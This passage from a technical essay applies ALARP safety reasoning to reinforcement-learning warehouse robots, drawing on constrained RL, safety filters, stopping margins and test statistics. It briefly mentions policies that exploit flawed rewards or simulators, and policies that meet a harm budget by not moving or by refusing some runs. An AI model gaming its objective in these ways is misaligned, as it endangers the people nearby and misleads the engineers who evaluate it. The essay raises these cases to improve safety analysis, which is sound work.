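Under a power law, each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the failures above K, which is 29% if k is 0.5. Out of 100 removable failures, the first doubling then removes about 29, the second 21 and the third 15, while each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. The cost per failure removed therefore rises with each doubling by a factor of 2^(1+k), or about 2.8 when k is 0.5. For any k between 0 and 1, that cost rises tenfold in fewer than four doublings, so only a few doublings separate one that the company plainly has to pay for from one that it can plainly refuse.

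Training doesn't change the constant K, so K drops out of the marginal rule and has no bearing on whether the company must do the next doubling. It does affect whether the robot can get under a separate ceiling on risk. Baniodeh and colleagues are not sure that their K is a property of driving itself. The curve might also have flattened because they had too little data, because the models trained on the same data several times, or because the perception system passed on only some of what it detected. A developer could change any of these, so each change is another option to appraise.

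Returns from further training diminish partly because common situations make up most of the data and a model learns them early. A warehouse robot passes pickers in clear aisles all day, but it may rarely meet one who steps backwards off a ladder into its path. Most of the later training time goes to situations the robot already handles well.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar curve. The researchers trained imitation and reinforcement learning models on growing numbers of traffic scenes, with three runs from different random starting points for each. In a simulator, on scenes not used in training, the imitation models' collisions and departures from the road approached a plateau after about 20,000 training scenes. The researchers stopped the reinforcement learning runs at 10,000 scenes, where performance had nearly converged. Waymo's data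 held 59.8 million segments of driving. The two data sets are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a plateau can come from the model's design rather than the task. Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged the network and the data together, and found that the network should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the number of examples. A company that only adds data to a fixed network may therefore reach a plateau early.

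Waymo's curve also reflects more than danger, because a car failed a scenario if it drove too slowly as well as if it hit something. The team adjusted the models until all were about equally assertive, judged by how often each ran well ahead of the human driver or fell well behind. Otherwise a timid model could have avoided collisions by barely moving. The robot company should likewise compare its policies at the same delivery rate, or count the lost deliveries as part of the sacrifice.

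### When more training makes a policy less safe

Training improves a policy's score, which may not match what the developer wants. If the reward or the simulator has a flaw, longer training gives the policy more chances to exploit it. If the software had used the misprinted reward formula from the AMLAS-RL example, another 500 episodes would have increased the danger. Similarly, if simulated pickers always step aside, the robot could learn to drive straight at people, and more training would reduce collisions in simulation while increasing real ones.

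A network can also lose an earlier skill when it trains on something new, because the new training changes the same adjustable numbers that produced the old behaviour. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A robot trained overnight on a new warehouse layout may brake less reliably in the old one, and the company may not notice unless it repeats the old tests.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in harm after further training. It studies vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In simulated homes, the robot has to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from another room. Each episode's cost is the number of unsafe events, such as knocking over fragile items or repeatedly colliding in a corner. One model, SPOC, had learned only by imitation. Another, FLaRe, was trained further with reinforcement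 learning that rewarded task success and ignored safety.

On the fetching task, SPOC succeeded in 14% of episodes at an average cost of 14.0 per episode, and FLaRe, which had more training, succeeded in 60.5% at an average cost of 43.4. The extra training roughly tripled the harm per episode on this task, but slightly reduced it on the other two. Cost per successful fetch fell from about 100 to 72, which would matter to an operator who needs a fixed number of fetches. But a person who shares a room with the robot all day would be in more danger from FLaRe.

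The difference was larger when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that almost guaranteed failure. SPOC's cost averaged 14.6, and FLaRe's averaged 71.7 as it repeatedly collided with things without getting any closer to its goal. The warehouse equivalent is a robot sent to a bay blocked with pallets. A developer that tests only jobs the robot can finish won't see this kind of harm.

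The content of training also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own safety-constrained policy in simple one-room scenes without the usual hazards, its safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.01, compared with 1.85 when they used the same method on the full set of scenes. Its success rate was also lower, at 64.5% compared with 86.5%. A night of training on hard cases may therefore be worth more than several nights on easy ones, and the company should list the two as separate options.

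Most of these experiments used simulators, where a collision injures nobody. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), collecting rewards from physical robots is expensive, and unsafe exploration has physical consequences. If the company trains on real robots, it has to subtract any injuries during training from those the better policy will prevent.

### How much training a developer can't refuse

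The company can't reasonably refuse extra training where it would sharply reduce collisions, and it can find that range before paying for the final run. Trial runs at a sixteenth, an eighth and a quarter of the planned compute together cost less than half as much as the full run. They give three points on the curve of collisions against compute, enough to estimate roughly how much the next doubling would reduce collisions. The company can then apply the marginal rule to that doubling.

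A company can refuse a longer training run if its tests on realistic hazards show collisions rising, even when the training reward is still going up. It should then keep the safer earlier version and look for the flaw in the reward, the simulator or the training data. Correcting the flaw may cost little, but the company would then have to measure again how collisions change with training. A company that measured only reward can't show when more training stopped reducing collisions quickly.

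### What a constrained algorithm does when d falls

Lowering d works differently, because it changes the balance between reward and harm in training. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a library of safe-learning algorithms, gives the rule that a Lagrangian method uses to adjust the multiplier λ:

λ_(k+1) = max( λ_k + η · (J_C(π) − d), 0 )

where k counts the updates and η is a small step size.

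If a policy costs exactly 25 per episode under a budget of 25 and the budget drops to 10, the policy is 15 over, so with η at 0.01 the first update adds 0.15 to λ. Training then steers the policy away from any action that earns less than λ in extra reward for each extra unit of cost. The policy first gives up the risks that earn the least reward per unit of cost, such as cutting past a busy packing table to save two seconds. If the cost is still above 10, λ rises again and the policy gives up shortcuts that earn more. Once the cost falls below 10, λ drifts down and the policy takes some of those risks again. When training settles, λ is higher than it was under the old budget.

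Training doesn't always settle. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the cost and the multiplier λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step with each other. The paper damps the oscillations with PID control, an engineering method that responds to the size and trend of the current error as well as its accumulated total. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to timing. For a fixed policy, the best penalty is zero while the average cost is within d and switches on only after a violation, and delayed cost estimates can make the response even later. A developer that stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore release a policy from the unsafe half of a cycle. Because the budget d is only a target, the developer has to measure the cost of the policy it releases.

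Some algorithms don't use a multiplier. According to *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe-learning methods, the CRPO algorithm takes a step that improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces the cost when it is not.

There is usually a budget below which the robot can't do its job. If every delivery means crossing an aisle full of pickers, and even the most careful crossing uses 3 units of the budget, no policy can complete every delivery on a budget of 2. A Lagrangian method would raise λ until the penalty for crossing outweighed the reward for delivering. The robot would then meet the budget by staying parked. Because d limits an average, a policy could also meet it by delivering on two runs in three and refusing the rest.

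How much reward the policy loses before that point depends on whether the task requires the risk. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) includes tasks that reward a simulated robot for speed and count a cost when it goes too fast, so reward and safety conflict directly. On a four-legged robot with two controllers, an unconstrained algorithm earned a reward of 4,260 at a cost of 894, while its Lagrangian version earned 2,423, or 43% less, at a cost of zero. On Car Goal, where a simulated car has to reach a target while avoiding hazards, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 19.88 without constraints and 0.22 with its own method. The task score fell from 2.96 to 2.81, much less than the variation between episodes.

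In the same Car Goal results, a PID Lagrangian method cut the average cost, J_C, by 31%, to 13.72, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 68 to 83. Those rare bad episodes are the ones most likely to include a serious injury, so the company should look beyond the average.

### Policies that take the budget as an input

Comparing ten budgets would normally mean training ten policies. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy that receives the budget as an input alongside its observations, so an operator can change the budget after training. Their method learns to estimate future reward and cost for budgets it has not trained on, works out the best allowed mix of actions for each budget, and trains a single network to reproduce those mixes.

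Training used budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and testing used budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The robots were a simulated ball, car, drone and four-legged "ant". The Run tasks rewarded speed and added cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. The Circle tasks rewarded following a circle that was larger than the safe area. The table compares the method with an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm (SAC-Lag) that also received the budget as an input, and with a weighted blend of policies trained separately for each budget by another Lagrangian algorithm (TRPO-Lag). Each cell gives the average reward, then the average amount by which the cost exceeded the budget, over five seeds with 50 episodes each.

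| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | SAC-Lag with the budget as an input | Blend of TRPO-Lag policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711; 0.59 | 774; 5.32 | 699; 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406; 1.60 | 332; 12.18 | 461; 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631; 0.32 | 694; 13.24 | 381; 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459; 0.23 | 356; 8.66 | 462; 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661; 3.13 | 616; 8.47 | 630; 0.22 |

The conditioned policy stayed closest to its budget on every task except Ant-Run, where the blend did better. Its reward and cost also changed smoothly as the budget changed. When the budget was simply added as an input to an ordinary algorithm, the cost ran well over budget on all five tasks. Training the blend on six budgets instead of three only reduced its average excess across four of the tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, while the conditioned policy averaged 0.69 with three.

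An excess of 3 on Ant-Run would put the cost 30% over a budget of 10, so an operator who lowers the budget from 20 to 10 can't assume that harm will halve. Budgets of 10 and 15 are also lower than any the policy trained on. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on the excess that shrinks as the number of training budgets grows, but the proof assumes that the estimates of reward and cost have a particular mathematical form.

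*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes another method with a threshold that an operator can adjust at test time. The method earned more reward at lower cost than three standard constrained algorithms across the thresholds tested.

Yao and colleagues' method needs more computing than ordinary Lagrangian training, but the company would have to weigh that expense only once. Tightening the budget later requires no retraining, so the remaining sacrifice is lost deliveries and whatever testing the new setting needs. The company could also tighten the budget only in the riskiest places, as HSE expects when a measure would cost too much everywhere. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that uses different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. Similarly, the robot could use a strict budget beside the loading bay and a looser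 one in an aisle closed to people. An operator that leaves such a setting at its loosest value will need a good reason.

### Cutting harm without losing the task

After measuring the harm from task-only training, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of household robot with a Lagrangian method, setting the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had settled at. The simulator supplied 150,000 indoor scenes with deliberate hazards, such as narrow corners, a knife balanced on a table edge and stoves that the robot must not touch. The next table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode. The penalty column shows a version of FLaRe that had no budget but subtracted safety costs from its reward.

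| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | Penalty in the reward | Budget (SafeVLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.36 | 75.0%; 4.76 | 86.5%; 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.08 | 91.8%; 7.50 | 92.8%; 0.37 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%; 43.36 | 45.0%; 18.19 | 63.7%; 8.08 |

The budget cut the total cost across the three tasks by 84%, and the success rate rose slightly on each. Elsewhere the paper gives the cost of fetching as 8.98 instead of 8.08, which would make the reduction 82%.

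In theory, a tighter budget can't increase the best possible reward, so FLaRe's policy was not the best available. Much of the harm it caused also didn't help it complete the task. FLaRe was more likely to fail in episodes where it caused a lot of harm, probably because a robot that keeps hitting a door frame doesn't reach the next room. When harm and failure go together, the company can reduce both at once. The company's sacrifice is then the work of defining the hazards, building them into the simulator and running the training, which took 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task.

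A policy can cut its safety violations by a large percentage and still do a good deal of harm. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, retested SafeVLA on five tasks while developing a rival method. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. SafeVLA did better than an unconstrained model on every task, raising success from 30% to 34% on one navigation task and from 10% to 34% on a task with a robot arm. But it still failed in at least 41% of episodes on every task.

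Some of that harm depends on conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing the colours in the scene raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.37 to 1.82, though success fell by less than three percentage points. On Tayal and Nambi's navigation task, changes in colour or lighting raised SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to about 22.7. Zhang and colleagues also moved a policy to a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or cost for it. The warehouse company therefore couldn't enter an 84% reduction in its own appraisal, and would have to measure the reduction in its own aisles and lighting.

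Tayal and Nambi blame part of the remaining trade-off on the Lagrangian penalty, which makes the policy too cautious because it applies to every state, including safe ones. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. Training pursues only the task if it can, and only safety if it can't. On the navigation task, this gave 54% success and a cost of 6.9, compared with 33% and 7.8 when they used the same safety estimate as an ordinary penalty. They claim an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but their own results give about 55% if the costs are added together, or 47% if each task counts equally.

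*SHAPO* (2026) likewise reports that adding its technique to existing algorithms improved the trade-off between reward and cost on every task tested. A price of risk measured with one algorithm may therefore be higher than necessary. The company should try at least one other credible algorithm before claiming that a tighter budget would reduce deliveries too much.

### How far a developer has to tighten the budget

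The company has little justification for refusing any tightening that leaves task performance unchanged, because it only has to pay for training and testing the policy. If it has optimised only for deliveries, it can probably reduce risk this way, and it should check before setting any budget. Once further tightening reduces performance, it can stop where the sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. It can refuse a budget that would leave the robot parked, but it should then ask whether a different route would remove the need to cross the aisle.

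On the object-finding task, Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of 50%, 20% and 10% of FLaRe's cost of 11.6, or about 5.8, 2.3 and 1.2. The measured cost fell with each tighter budget, but the strictest appeared to reduce success slightly, so they chose 20% as the best balance. On that evidence, a developer of the same robot could not reasonably have stopped at 50%. To reject the 10% budget, the developer would have to show that the few extra failed searches matter far more than the harm avoided.

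## What safety filters and larger margins cost

The robot company can also reduce risk without retraining the policy, by adding a safety filter or a wider safety margin that restricts how the robot acts on the policy's output. The drawbacks arise mostly during operation, when deliveries are slower and the robot stops unnecessarily, and some of the risk may move to other people.

### How a safety filter works

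In the warehouse, a safety filter would run between the policy and the wheels, perhaps ten times a second. Each time, the policy proposes an action, such as continuing at 1.5 metres a second. The filter predicts where that action would leave the robot and checks whether the robot could still avoid a collision from there, for example by braking. If so, the filter passes the action to the wheels unchanged; otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that passes the check, such as slowing to 1.3 metres a second. The filter logs each substitution so engineers can calculate the intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the filter overrode the policy.

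Engineers often write the check as a control barrier function, a score h(s) that is zero or more whenever the state s is safe. For the robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person ahead minus the distance the robot needs to stop. At each step the filter solves

minimise ‖a − a_π‖² subject to h(s_(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(s_t)

Here a_π is the policy's proposed action, a is the action the robot will take, and s_(t+1) is the state the filter predicts will follow. If h starts at zero or above and every action meets the condition, h never falls below zero.

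The tuning parameter γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the fraction of its remaining room, h, that the robot may use up in one step. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres a second towards a picker who is standing still, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The robot then loses 0.15 metres of room per step. With γ at 0.2, the filter starts to slow it when h drops below 0.75 metres, because 0.15 metres is then more than a fifth of the remaining room. With γ at 1, the filter does not slow it until h drops below 0.15 metres, and with γ at 0.1 it starts at 1.5 metres. A small γ therefore works like a wider margin that shrinks as the robot slows down.

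*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. For the robot and the standing picker, setting γ to 1 has the same effect. Computing that set exactly is impractical for a machine with many moving parts, so developers use a smaller one. If the set is too small, the filter may prevent the policy from doing its task well.

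A filter that always picks the nearest safe action can also cause more disruption than necessary over a whole journey, because a small sideways correction may push a robot into a corner where it needs much larger ones. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the corrections that each action would make necessary later. In simulations of a drone flying past two obstacles from 100 starting positions, their filter roughly halved the average total correction while enforcing the same safety condition. As with training algorithms, the warehouse company should therefore try a better design before rejecting a filter as too disruptive.

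### What filters cost in tests

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained simulated machines with and without a barrier filter. They had no exact model of the machines, so they fitted an approximate one to 10,000 steps of random movement. The cart had to stay within 20 centimetres of the centre, the drone above a minimum height, and the two running robots below a speed limit. The next table gives the average reward, then the share of time steps on which the machine broke its limit, over three training runs.

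| Task | No safety method | Barrier filter | Cost budget, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole on a set path | 95.6; 35.0% | 97.0; 0% | 20.8; 33.2% |
| Drone on a set path | 195.8; 12.5% | 170.6; 0.4% | 194.3; 1.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 3,803; 77.8% | 2,607; 37.0% | 2,801; 3.3% |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 7,741; 97.9% | 2,290; 82.8% | 6,781; 97.7% |

On the cart, the filter removed every violation without reducing reward. By the end of training it was overriding only about 0.02% of actions, because the policy had learned to stay within the limit. On the drone, the filter greatly reduced violations but lowered reward by 13%. The cost budget achieved most of that reduction in violations while lowering reward by less than 1%, so a developer that already had a cost budget would need to decide whether the filter's further reduction was worth losing another 12% of the reward.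 On the walker, the cost budget gave higher reward and fewer violations than the filter. On the half-cheetah, the filter lowered reward by 70%, and the policy still broke the speed limit on five steps in six.

Tightening the walker's filter gave worse results. With γ at 0.9, as in the table, the walker kept most of its reward. With γ at 0.7, the filter overrode 85% of actions, and reward fell to about 26. Violations dropped to 6.7%, but mainly because the walker had largely stopped walking. At 0.5, the filter could not meet its condition on most steps, so it relaxed the condition, and violations rose to 84.5%. Kushwaha and Biron ran each of the two stricter settings only once, so these figures are rough.

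Filters also take time to compute. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) reports under 5 milliseconds per decision, during which the warehouse robot would travel less than a centimetre. The more elaborate filter in *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026), built for a four-legged robot crossing cluttered floors, takes much longer. It simulates the next few footsteps in full physical detail and, if it predicts a collision, searches for safer places to put the feet. On the real robot, each search took about 200 milliseconds for six footsteps and 400 milliseconds for eight. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 30 to 60 centimetres in that time.

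The policy keeps the robot moving during the search, so a slower search can make the robot less safe even when it finds a better plan. In one simulated comparison, Shirwatkar and colleagues increased the number of search rounds from three to six. Planned violations fell from 9.1 to 6.5, but the number of time steps on which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8, because the plans were out of date by the time the robot acted on them. A developer who judges a filter only by its predictions could therefore use more computing and increase the harm.

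Some of the lost performance comes from adding the filter to a policy that has never trained with one. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of filters for complex machines, task reward fell and safety was slightly worse when the policy did not train through its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) explains that when a policy ignores safety, the filter intervenes often, and that large corrections make the filter's simplified calculations less accurate. Its method penalises the policy during training for proposing actions far from those the filter would allow. For a fleet already in service, the company would have to appraise both adding the filter now and adding it with a retrained policy.

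### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter can only check the future that its model predicts. Kushwaha and Biron measured how far their model's predictions missed and added an allowance, e, to the barrier condition:

h(s_(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(s_t) + e

The allowance was about 0.001 for the cart and the drone, 0.70 for the walker and 1.78 for the half-cheetah. When a running robot's foot hits the ground, its speed changes too abruptly for the model to predict. If e is larger than the room the robot has, the robot may have no action that meets the condition, and the filter lets through one that fails it. Kushwaha and Biron could calculate e before training and found that it predicted how well the filter would work. The warehouse company could run the same inexpensive check before buying a filter. It should use data from its trained policy, because a model that predicts random movement well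 may fail in the situations the policy tends to steer the robot into.

Simpler models did worse in Shirwatkar and colleagues' tests too. Two standard filters that treated the four-legged robot as a unicycle let it hit more obstacles than the filter that used the full simulation, and changed its planned steps more. With the full simulation, the robot still hit some obstacles, mostly while a leg was swinging or when the policy took extra steps, which the filter did not control. In all these simulations the filter also had a perfect map of the obstacles, which no warehouse can provide.

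The most striking failure is in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), which simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes. A trained policy flew the drones and could speed up, slow down or hold speed. It rarely let two drones pass within 100 metres of each other when their satellite positions were accurate. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres in whatever way best hid the danger. They tested two filters, both of which calculated the most dangerous traffic consistent with the corrupted data. One checked the policy's actions against a barrier condition in that worst case. The other gave the worst-case positions to the policy and let it choose the action.

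The first filter made no measurable difference to near-collisions, even at a setting where it overrode almost every action. The second reduced them from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all levels of corruption. Zongo and Wei explain that the barrier condition looks only one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, so overriding single steps interrupts them. They do not conclude that barrier filters are useless in general. Theirs used a hand-written score, and they had not trained the policy with it. A developer can still prove something about a filter on actions whatever the policy does, though the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. A company that tests one kind of filter and finds no benefit may still benefit from the other kind.

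A filter's performance can also depend on the policy it corrects. In *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), filters learned from data performed poorly on a camera-based navigation task when they corrected a simple controller that headed for the goal, but one of them allowed no collisions when it corrected controllers trained by imitation. The company should therefore repeat the filter's tests whenever it releases a new policy, and count those tests as part of the filter's cost.

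### Stopping distance

A safety margin avoids most of these difficulties because a developer can work it out from a few physical quantities. Suppose a robot travels at speed v when a person appears in its path. It continues at that speed for its reaction time ρ, so it covers a distance of vρ before braking. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, and covers another v²/(2a). With a margin m, the distance it has to keep clear is

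d = vρ + v²/(2a) + m

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot travels 0.3 metres while reacting and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs 1.425 metres to stop before any margin is added.

The margin has to cover any error in the formula. If dust on the floor reduces braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs another 28 centimetres. If a slow filter adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time, it needs another 60 centimetres. The formula also assumes the person stands still. A picker who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.55 metres in the 1.7 seconds it takes to stop, which is far more than the robot's stopping distance.

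Reducing speed has a similar effect to widening the margin. At half the speed, the robot needs only 0.43 metres to stop, which frees almost a metre of space, but it takes twice as long to cover the same floor. Brakes twice as strong would cut the stopping distance from 1.425 metres to 0.86 without reducing the robot's travel speed, although they might throw its load. The company can combine these options.

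### How a margin closes an aisle

A wider margin costs little on an open floor and a great deal between shelves. Suppose the robot keeps distance d from people on every side, because a picker may step in front of it as it passes. The robot is 0.8 metres wide and the picker takes up 0.6, so an aisle of width W leaves W − 1.4 metres between them. Call this gap c. The highest speed at which the robot can pass is then

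v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2a(c − m))

The next table gives that speed in metres per second, up to the robot's normal 1.5.

| Margin | 3-metre aisle | 2.5-metre aisle | 2-metre aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 30 cm | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 60 cm | 1.2 | 0.8 | cannot pass |
| 1 m | 0.9 | 0.3 | cannot pass |

In the narrowest aisle, most of the delay comes from the last few centimetres of margin. If the robot has to slow down for two metres to get past a picker, passing takes about 3 seconds with a 30-centimetre margin, 7 seconds with 50 centimetres and 45 seconds with 59. At 60 centimetres the robot cannot pass, so it cannot reach goods stored beyond the picker until the picker leaves.

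The marginal rule applies to safety margins as well as to training. The lost time rises steeply just before the margin closes the aisle, so the company can see roughly where it will refuse to go further. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which tells inspectors how to assess designs, notes that working down from the safest option is particularly useful for finding step changes in risk or sacrifice. HSE also expects firms to consider costly measures location by location, so the company can't reject a 60-centimetre margin in wider aisles just because it would block a two-metre one. In the narrow aisle, the company could send robots only when the pickers are elsewhere, which removes the hazard and the need for the margin.

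### Robots that stop too often

Lost deliveries are the easiest part of the sacrifice to measure. A cautious robot also causes problems when it stops where nobody expected it to. If it doesn't move at all, like the walker with the strict filter, its collision rate is low, but the goods still have to reach the packing tables. People then carry them by hand and strain their backs, or fetch them with a forklift that has no filter.

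A robot that brakes unnecessarily is also a hazard to whatever is behind it. AMLAS limits false detections of stop signs for a similar reason. Suppose a forklift follows the robot at 1.5 metres a second, and its driver takes one second to react. If both machines brake at 1 metre per second squared, the driver needs a gap of at least 1.5 metres to avoid hitting the robot. If the robot brakes twice as hard as the forklift can, the driver needs 2.06 metres. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that most existing filters either pass an action or replace it. The robot may therefore brake suddenly, without first slowing gently enough to warn the driver.

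Staff who lose time to false stops may switch the protection off, so a strict filter can protect people less than a looser one. Suppose a strict filter prevents 80% of contacts while it is running, but supervisors turn it off for 30% of the working day. If the danger is the same all day, it prevents 56% of contacts. A looser filter that prevents 65% and that nobody turns off would be safer and cheaper. The company can check which case applies by logging the hours each filter is off, as well as its interventions.

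### How to count risk that moves

HSE's principles for its inspectors include a rule for measures that transfer risk to other people. If the transferred risk comes from the same hazard, the duty-holder subtracts it from the measure's benefit. HSE's example is an extractor fan that protects workers by blowing fumes out towards the public. If the transferred risk comes from a different hazard, the duty-holder reduces it separately to as low as reasonably practicable. Scaffold fans, for instance, protect passers-by from falling tools but expose the scaffolders who put them up to a fall. The duty-holder should provide the fans and make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. But if the scaffolders' risk, once controlled, would still be greater than the controlled risk to passers-by, the duty-holder should not introduce the fans.

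In the warehouse, collisions with forklifts are probably the same hazard as collisions with pickers, since both involve vehicles moving among people. Suppose a stricter filter would cost £60,000 in lost deliveries and prevent half an injury over the robots' working life. If an injury is valued at £100,000 and the disproportion factor is 3, the company must accept a cost of up to £150,000, so it must fit the filter. But if the extra braking causes 0.35 injuries to forklift drivers, the filter prevents a net 0.15 of an injury. The limit falls to £45,000, and the company can refuse. If it had counted only the robots' own collisions, it would have wrongly concluded that it had to fit the filter.

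Back strain from carrying goods by hand is a different hazard, so the company can't simply subtract it. It would first have to look for ways to control the strain, such as trolleys or lighter boxes. The strain injuries would rule out the filter only if they remained more serious than the collisions. HSE doesn't say whether the price of the trolleys counts towards the filter's sacrifice, but it allows costs that are necessary to implement a measure. The company could therefore reasonably include the trolleys if nobody would otherwise need them.

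HSE also asks designers to consider whether a measure meant for emergencies adds risk in normal operation. Zongo and Wei's second filter is an example. When satellite positions were accurate, it raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, because the policy was reacting to danger that wasn't there. That is about two events versus eight in 100 episodes, so the increase is uncertain. If these figures are right, the filter adds 0.06 near-collisions per episode when positions are accurate and removes 0.17 when they are mildly corrupted. It would then do more harm than good unless positions were corrupted in more than about a quarter of episodes. Drones that could detect the corruption and turn the filter on only then would avoid the harm, but that ability would have its own cost.

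HSE expects duty-holders to take account of reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and it is easy to foresee that supervisors will disable a filter that keeps stopping their robots. A company that claims the full benefit of a strict filter therefore has to show that people will leave it on. HSE allows a firm to relax its controls when circumstances change, as long as the altered controls still reduce the risk ALARP. That will be hard to show if a supervisor wants to turn the filter off for the week before Christmas, when the aisles are most crowded.

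## Reductions too small to demonstrate

The warehouse company can widen its robots' safety margin from 50 centimetres to 51 by changing one number in the software. Showing that the extra centimetre prevented any collisions could take longer than the robots will last. Smaller reductions and rarer harms take more testing to demonstrate, so many of the company's options will be easy to apply but very hard to test.

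### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old policy causes a contact in a fraction p1 of trials and the new one in a smaller fraction p2, where a trial is an hour of work. The company runs n trials of each. The measured rates would differ by chance even if the two policies were equally safe. When contacts are rare, the typical size of that chance difference, known as the standard error, is about

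√((p1 + p2) / n)

Researchers conventionally accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which two equally safe policies would produce only 5% of the time. This is a test at 5% significance. They also want a good chance of detecting a difference that does exist. This chance is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the trials needed for each version:

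n ≈ 7.84 (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

| Contact rate of the old policy | Trials per version to show a halving | Trials per version to show a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 149,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 149 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 1.5 billion |

Tightening the robot's budget from 0.001 to 0.0009 contacts an hour cuts it by 10%. If the company had 100 robots working 2,000 hours a year each, and ran half of them on each policy, it would need about 15 years to confirm the improvement. Confirming even a halving would take about 47 contacts under the old policy and 24 under the new one, whatever the starting rate. A simulator could produce those contacts without hurting anyone, but a trial on the warehouse floor would require robots to hit people about 70 times.

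The formula also assumes that trials are independent. A robot that misjudges one badly lit corner will probably misjudge it again the next night, so ten contacts there are weaker evidence than ten in different places. The figures in the table are therefore closer to a minimum. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that researchers have estimated how much a false assumption of independence distorts an assessment.

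### Two collision rates for one policy

A difference due to chance can easily look like an improvement. In the AMLAS-RL experiment, Imrie and colleagues tested the same trained policy twice, with objects placed at random. The developers measured a collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 simulated missions, and the verification team measured 5.4% in 500. If the developers had retrained the vehicle between the two tests, they might have reported that retraining cut collisions by 29%.

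The standard error of the gap is

√(0.0756 × 0.9244 / 1,000 + 0.054 × 0.946 / 500) ≈ 0.0131

The difference between collision rates of 7.56% and 5.4% is about 1.65 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Two tests of the same policy would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. A rate of 7.56% would also mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. Demonstrating a real reduction of this size would take about 2,200 missions per version, which is easy to run in a simulator.

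### Getting more from each trial

The company can reduce the number of trials by running both policies through the same simulated hours, with the same pickers stepping out at the same moments. Hours in which both policies succeed, or both fail, then cancel out. If the old policy makes contact in 1 in 1,000 trials, and the new one prevents half of those contacts and causes no new ones, about 16,000 paired trials are enough, instead of 47,000 for each policy. If the new policy also causes some new contacts, more trials are needed.

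Another approach is to test only the dangerous situations. If a picker steps out in front of the robot in one of every 100 hours, and all contacts happen in those hours, testing only those hours raises the contact rate a hundredfold and cuts the number of trials needed by the same factor. To convert the result back into contacts per working hour, the company has to know how often such hours occur.

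HSE distinguishes uncertainty caused by sparse data from uncertainty about whether the model represents the process correctly. Another million simulated hours would reduce the first kind, but would not help the company find out whether real pickers move like simulated ones. Where nobody can test the alternatives rigorously, HSE relies on expert judgement and careful selection of the experts.

### From test results to a reliability claim

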